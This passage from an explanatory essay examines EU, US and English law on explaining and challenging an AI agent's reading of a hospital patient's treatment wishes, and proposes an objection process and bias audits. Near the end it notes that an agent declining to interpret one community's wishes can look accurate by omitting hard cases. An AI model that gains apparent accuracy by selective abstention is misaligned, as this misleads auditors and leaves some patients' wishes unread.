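Article 86 is the most promising rule for a family. When certain decisions are based on a high-risk system's output, it gives the person affected the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 is not in the postponed sections, so it seems to have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them start later, so a family would probably struggle to use it before December 2027.

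Mrs Lim's agent may never fall under Article 86, which covers only systems listed in Annex III. That list includes systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for healthcare, and systems for emergency triage. An agent that states what a patient would want does neither. If regulators classed it as a medical device, it could be high-risk on that basis, but Article 86 doesn't cover systems that are high-risk for that reason. The agent would come closer to being covered if a public hospital used it to decide who gets expensive care, a use some surrogates fear.

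The deployer must also have made the decision. If Mrs Lim used the agent privately and her daughter brought the results to the hospital, the hospital was probably not its deployer. Even if Article 86 applied, the right would belong to Mrs Lim as the person subject to the decision. Her daughter might exercise it for her under national rules on representation, but her son would have no obvious claim in his own name. He could still complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85, which is open to anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act.

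Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions about them. In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. If the company claimed trade secrets, it had to show the disputed information to the authority or court, which would weigh both sides' interests.

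The removal tests on Mrs Lim's evidence would provide much of this. But Article 15(1)(h) is aimed at decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the court treated a score as such a decision because a lender drew strongly on it. The rule might therefore cover an estimate that a doctor follows without further thought, but probably not one that a family meeting considers carefully. Families could then have a weaker right to an explanation when people use the agent responsibly.

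This right also belongs to Mrs Lim, and the GDPR does not protect the data of people who have died. Her son can ask for data about himself, which may include what his mother said about him in December, but the hospital would also have to consider her rights.

The new Product Liability Directive may matter more for compensation. It treats software as a product and will cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a developer to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses. Mansi and colleagues point out that whoever has access to the system has an advantage, which these rules would reduce. The family would still have to connect the misreading to a recognised harm, which is easier after a death than after four weeks of unwanted feeding.

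### The United States and England

Under American federal law, the main question is whether the software is a medical device. Software that supports a health professional's decisions can be exempt from device regulation if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. An agent that shows quotations with their dates has a better claim to this exemption than a fine-tuned model, because nobody can read the basis for the model's recommendations. The exemption does not cover software meant for patients or relatives, but an agent that only reports preferences may not be a device at all.

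In January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration relaxed its guidance for some software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. The new guidance is a poor fit for a feeding-tube decision, because the family needs to know Mrs Lim's values when more than one option is reasonable. Another federal rule requires certified health-record software to give users details of how developers built and tested its predictive tools, but HHS proposed removing that requirement in December 2025.

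Since January 2026, Texas has required healthcare providers to tell patients, or their personal representatives, when they use AI in a service or treatment. California requires a notice on clinical messages that generative AI writes to patients, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. In Texas, Mrs Lim's daughter would probably learn that the hospital had used an agent. Neither law would give her the agent's reasons or a way to challenge them, and neither would entitle her brother even to be told that AI was used.

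In England and Wales, relatives have a stronger position under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which doesn't mention AI. Section 4 requires whoever decides in a person's best interests to consider her past and present wishes, her beliefs and her values. Where practicable and appropriate, they must also take into account the views of anyone she named for consultation, anyone caring for her or interested in her welfare, and any attorney or court-appointed deputy. Mrs Lim's son qualifies as someone interested in her welfare. The list doesn't include AI agents, so consulting one can't replace calling him.

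In *Winspear v City Hospitals Sunderland* (2015), the High Court found that a hospital had acted unlawfully when a doctor placed a do-not-resuscitate notice on a 28-year-old man's file at night without telephoning his mother.

Section 4 also bears on how the agent weighed its evidence. It singles out written statements made while the person had capacity. Mrs Lim's "Do everything" is one, and her typed answers to the agent may be others. The section also forbids a decision based merely on a person's age, so a fall from 80% to 55% when her age and religion are left out should raise legal questions as well as statistical ones.

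### A workable way to object

None of these laws gives the son a quick way to correct the reading while his mother is alive. A hospital that uses such an agent should provide one. Suppose he finds the old phone on day 9 of the feeding trial.

Anyone the hospital would consult about Mrs Lim, and any staff member who cares for her, should be able to object. If she expresses an objection, by words or behaviour, a nurse should be able to file it for her. The form needs to ask only which entry is wrong and why. A relative who can't name the entry should still be able to write "this isn't my mother" and get help finding it.

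Objecting to the agent's reading is different from objecting to the decision. The reviewer should first ask the daughter and the doctor whether they would decide the same way without the agent, and write down their answers. If they would, correcting the agent's record will not change the outcome, and the son needs the hospital's ordinary process for disputes about treatment.

If the decision does depend on the disputed reading, the hospital should pause any step that is hard to undo. On day 9, staff would neither end the feeding trial because of the reading nor put in a long-term tube. Pain relief and emergency care would continue. Because every extra day of feeding is treatment that Mrs Lim may not have wanted, the pause should have a limit, perhaps 72 hours, with one extension if someone is waiting for specific evidence. After a review, a further objection to the same entry should require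 new evidence, or one relative could postpone a decision indefinitely.

The reviewers should not have taken part in the decision. They could be a clinician from another ward, the impartial reader, who can see any withheld material, and someone able to rerun the agent. The supplier can answer technical questions but should not judge its own product. Ahmad wants appeals to lead to structured human deliberation, preferably involving an ethics committee, so a son who disagrees with the reviewers should be able to request this next. In England and Wales, a court may have to decide. In *An NHS Trust v Y* (2018), which concerned tube feeding for a patient with a prolonged disorder of consciousness, the Supreme Court said doctors should apply to a court if those interested in the patient's welfare do not agree or the choice is finely balanced.

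The correction should become a new entry, and the mistaken version should stay in the record. For Mrs Lim it might read:

On day 9, her son disputed the low weight the agent had given to E3 ("do everything"), which led to Correction 1 on day 10. His new evidence was the messages before E3, in which he asked what she would want after a stroke like their neighbour's. A reviewer has read them on the son's phone and found that E3 was about a severe stroke, so the agent was wrong to treat it as too vague. With these messages included, the average estimate that she would decline a long-term tube falls from 80% to 35%, and nobody should rely on the earlier conclusion. We have not settled whether E3 replaces what she said in March about no longer knowing her family. We have told her daughter, her doctor and the ward nurses about the correction.

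The reviewer reads the messages on the phone itself because a relative could retype them or choose which ones to show. Everyone who saw the old summary needs to hear about the correction, since a nurse may still remember the earlier version. The supplier should learn what kind of mistake the agent made, without seeing the family's private messages, because the same agent may be discounting short, vague messages from other patients.

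If the reviewers reject an objection, they should give their reasons in writing and leave the objection in the record. A later investigator can then see that somebody raised the problem and how the hospital responded.

### Errors that only a comparison can reveal

Objections can correct one person's record, but they can't show whether the agent misreads some groups more often. Ahmad notes that medical records often contain less about the preferences of marginalised patients, and that a model trained on a whole population may represent minority values badly. Someone who talks to the agent in her second language may also make shorter, plainer remarks. If the agent fills the gaps with what most people want, her record will look as orderly as anyone else's. Her family might feel that the reading is wrong, but they couldn't tell whether the same was happening to hundreds of similar families.

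An audit has to compare many people. It is better to check the agent's readings against the answers of people who still have capacity, and see whether its errors fall more heavily on some groups, than to require the same rate of recommendations in every group. Ahmad reports that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, which he attributes to historical mistrust and cultural differences. An agent adjusted to recommend these orders equally often in every group could override what people want.

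Overall accuracy can hide an unequal pattern of errors, as in these invented results for 100 people in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct readings | 80 | 80 |
| Agent wrongly concluded that the person would refuse treatment | 10 | 18 |
| Agent wrongly concluded that the person would accept treatment | 10 | 2 |

The agent is 80% accurate for both groups, but people in group B would lose treatment they wanted nearly twice as often as people in group A. Ahmad suggests a heavier penalty for wrongly withholding resuscitation than for wrongly giving it. If wrongly withholding it counts five times as much, the total penalty is 60 for group A and 92 for group B. The factor of five is a moral judgement, and the hospital should publish it and let patients' groups dispute it. A lower factor may be right for a long-term feeding tube, since years of unwanted treatment are also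 a serious harm.

Most hospitals could not run such an audit alone, because auditors would need about 290 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%. Ahmad also wants them to check overlapping groups, such as older Black women, which would contain even fewer people. Suppliers or regulators would have to pool results from many providers. The audit should also count how often the agent reports that it lacks enough evidence, because an agent that declines to interpret one community's wishes may look accurate by leaving out the hard cases.

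Auditors need to know people's religion, ethnicity and health to make these comparisons, and data-protection law restricts the use of such information. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act added Article 4a, which permits its use where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Auditors may use it only if other data would not suffice, and they must tightly control access and delete the information afterwards. For systems that aren't high-risk, the article allows these audits but doesn't require them. In the United States, a federal rule adopted in 2024 requires hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use traits such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The rule covers Mrs Lim's age but does not list religion, so a hospital could comply without examining her religion, which may have affected her estimate.

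Counts of objections are easier to collect but harder to interpret. If families from one community rarely object, the agent may be reading their relatives well, or the families may distrust the hospital, have no interpreter, or not know that they can object. Auditors should telephone some of the families who didn't object and ask why.
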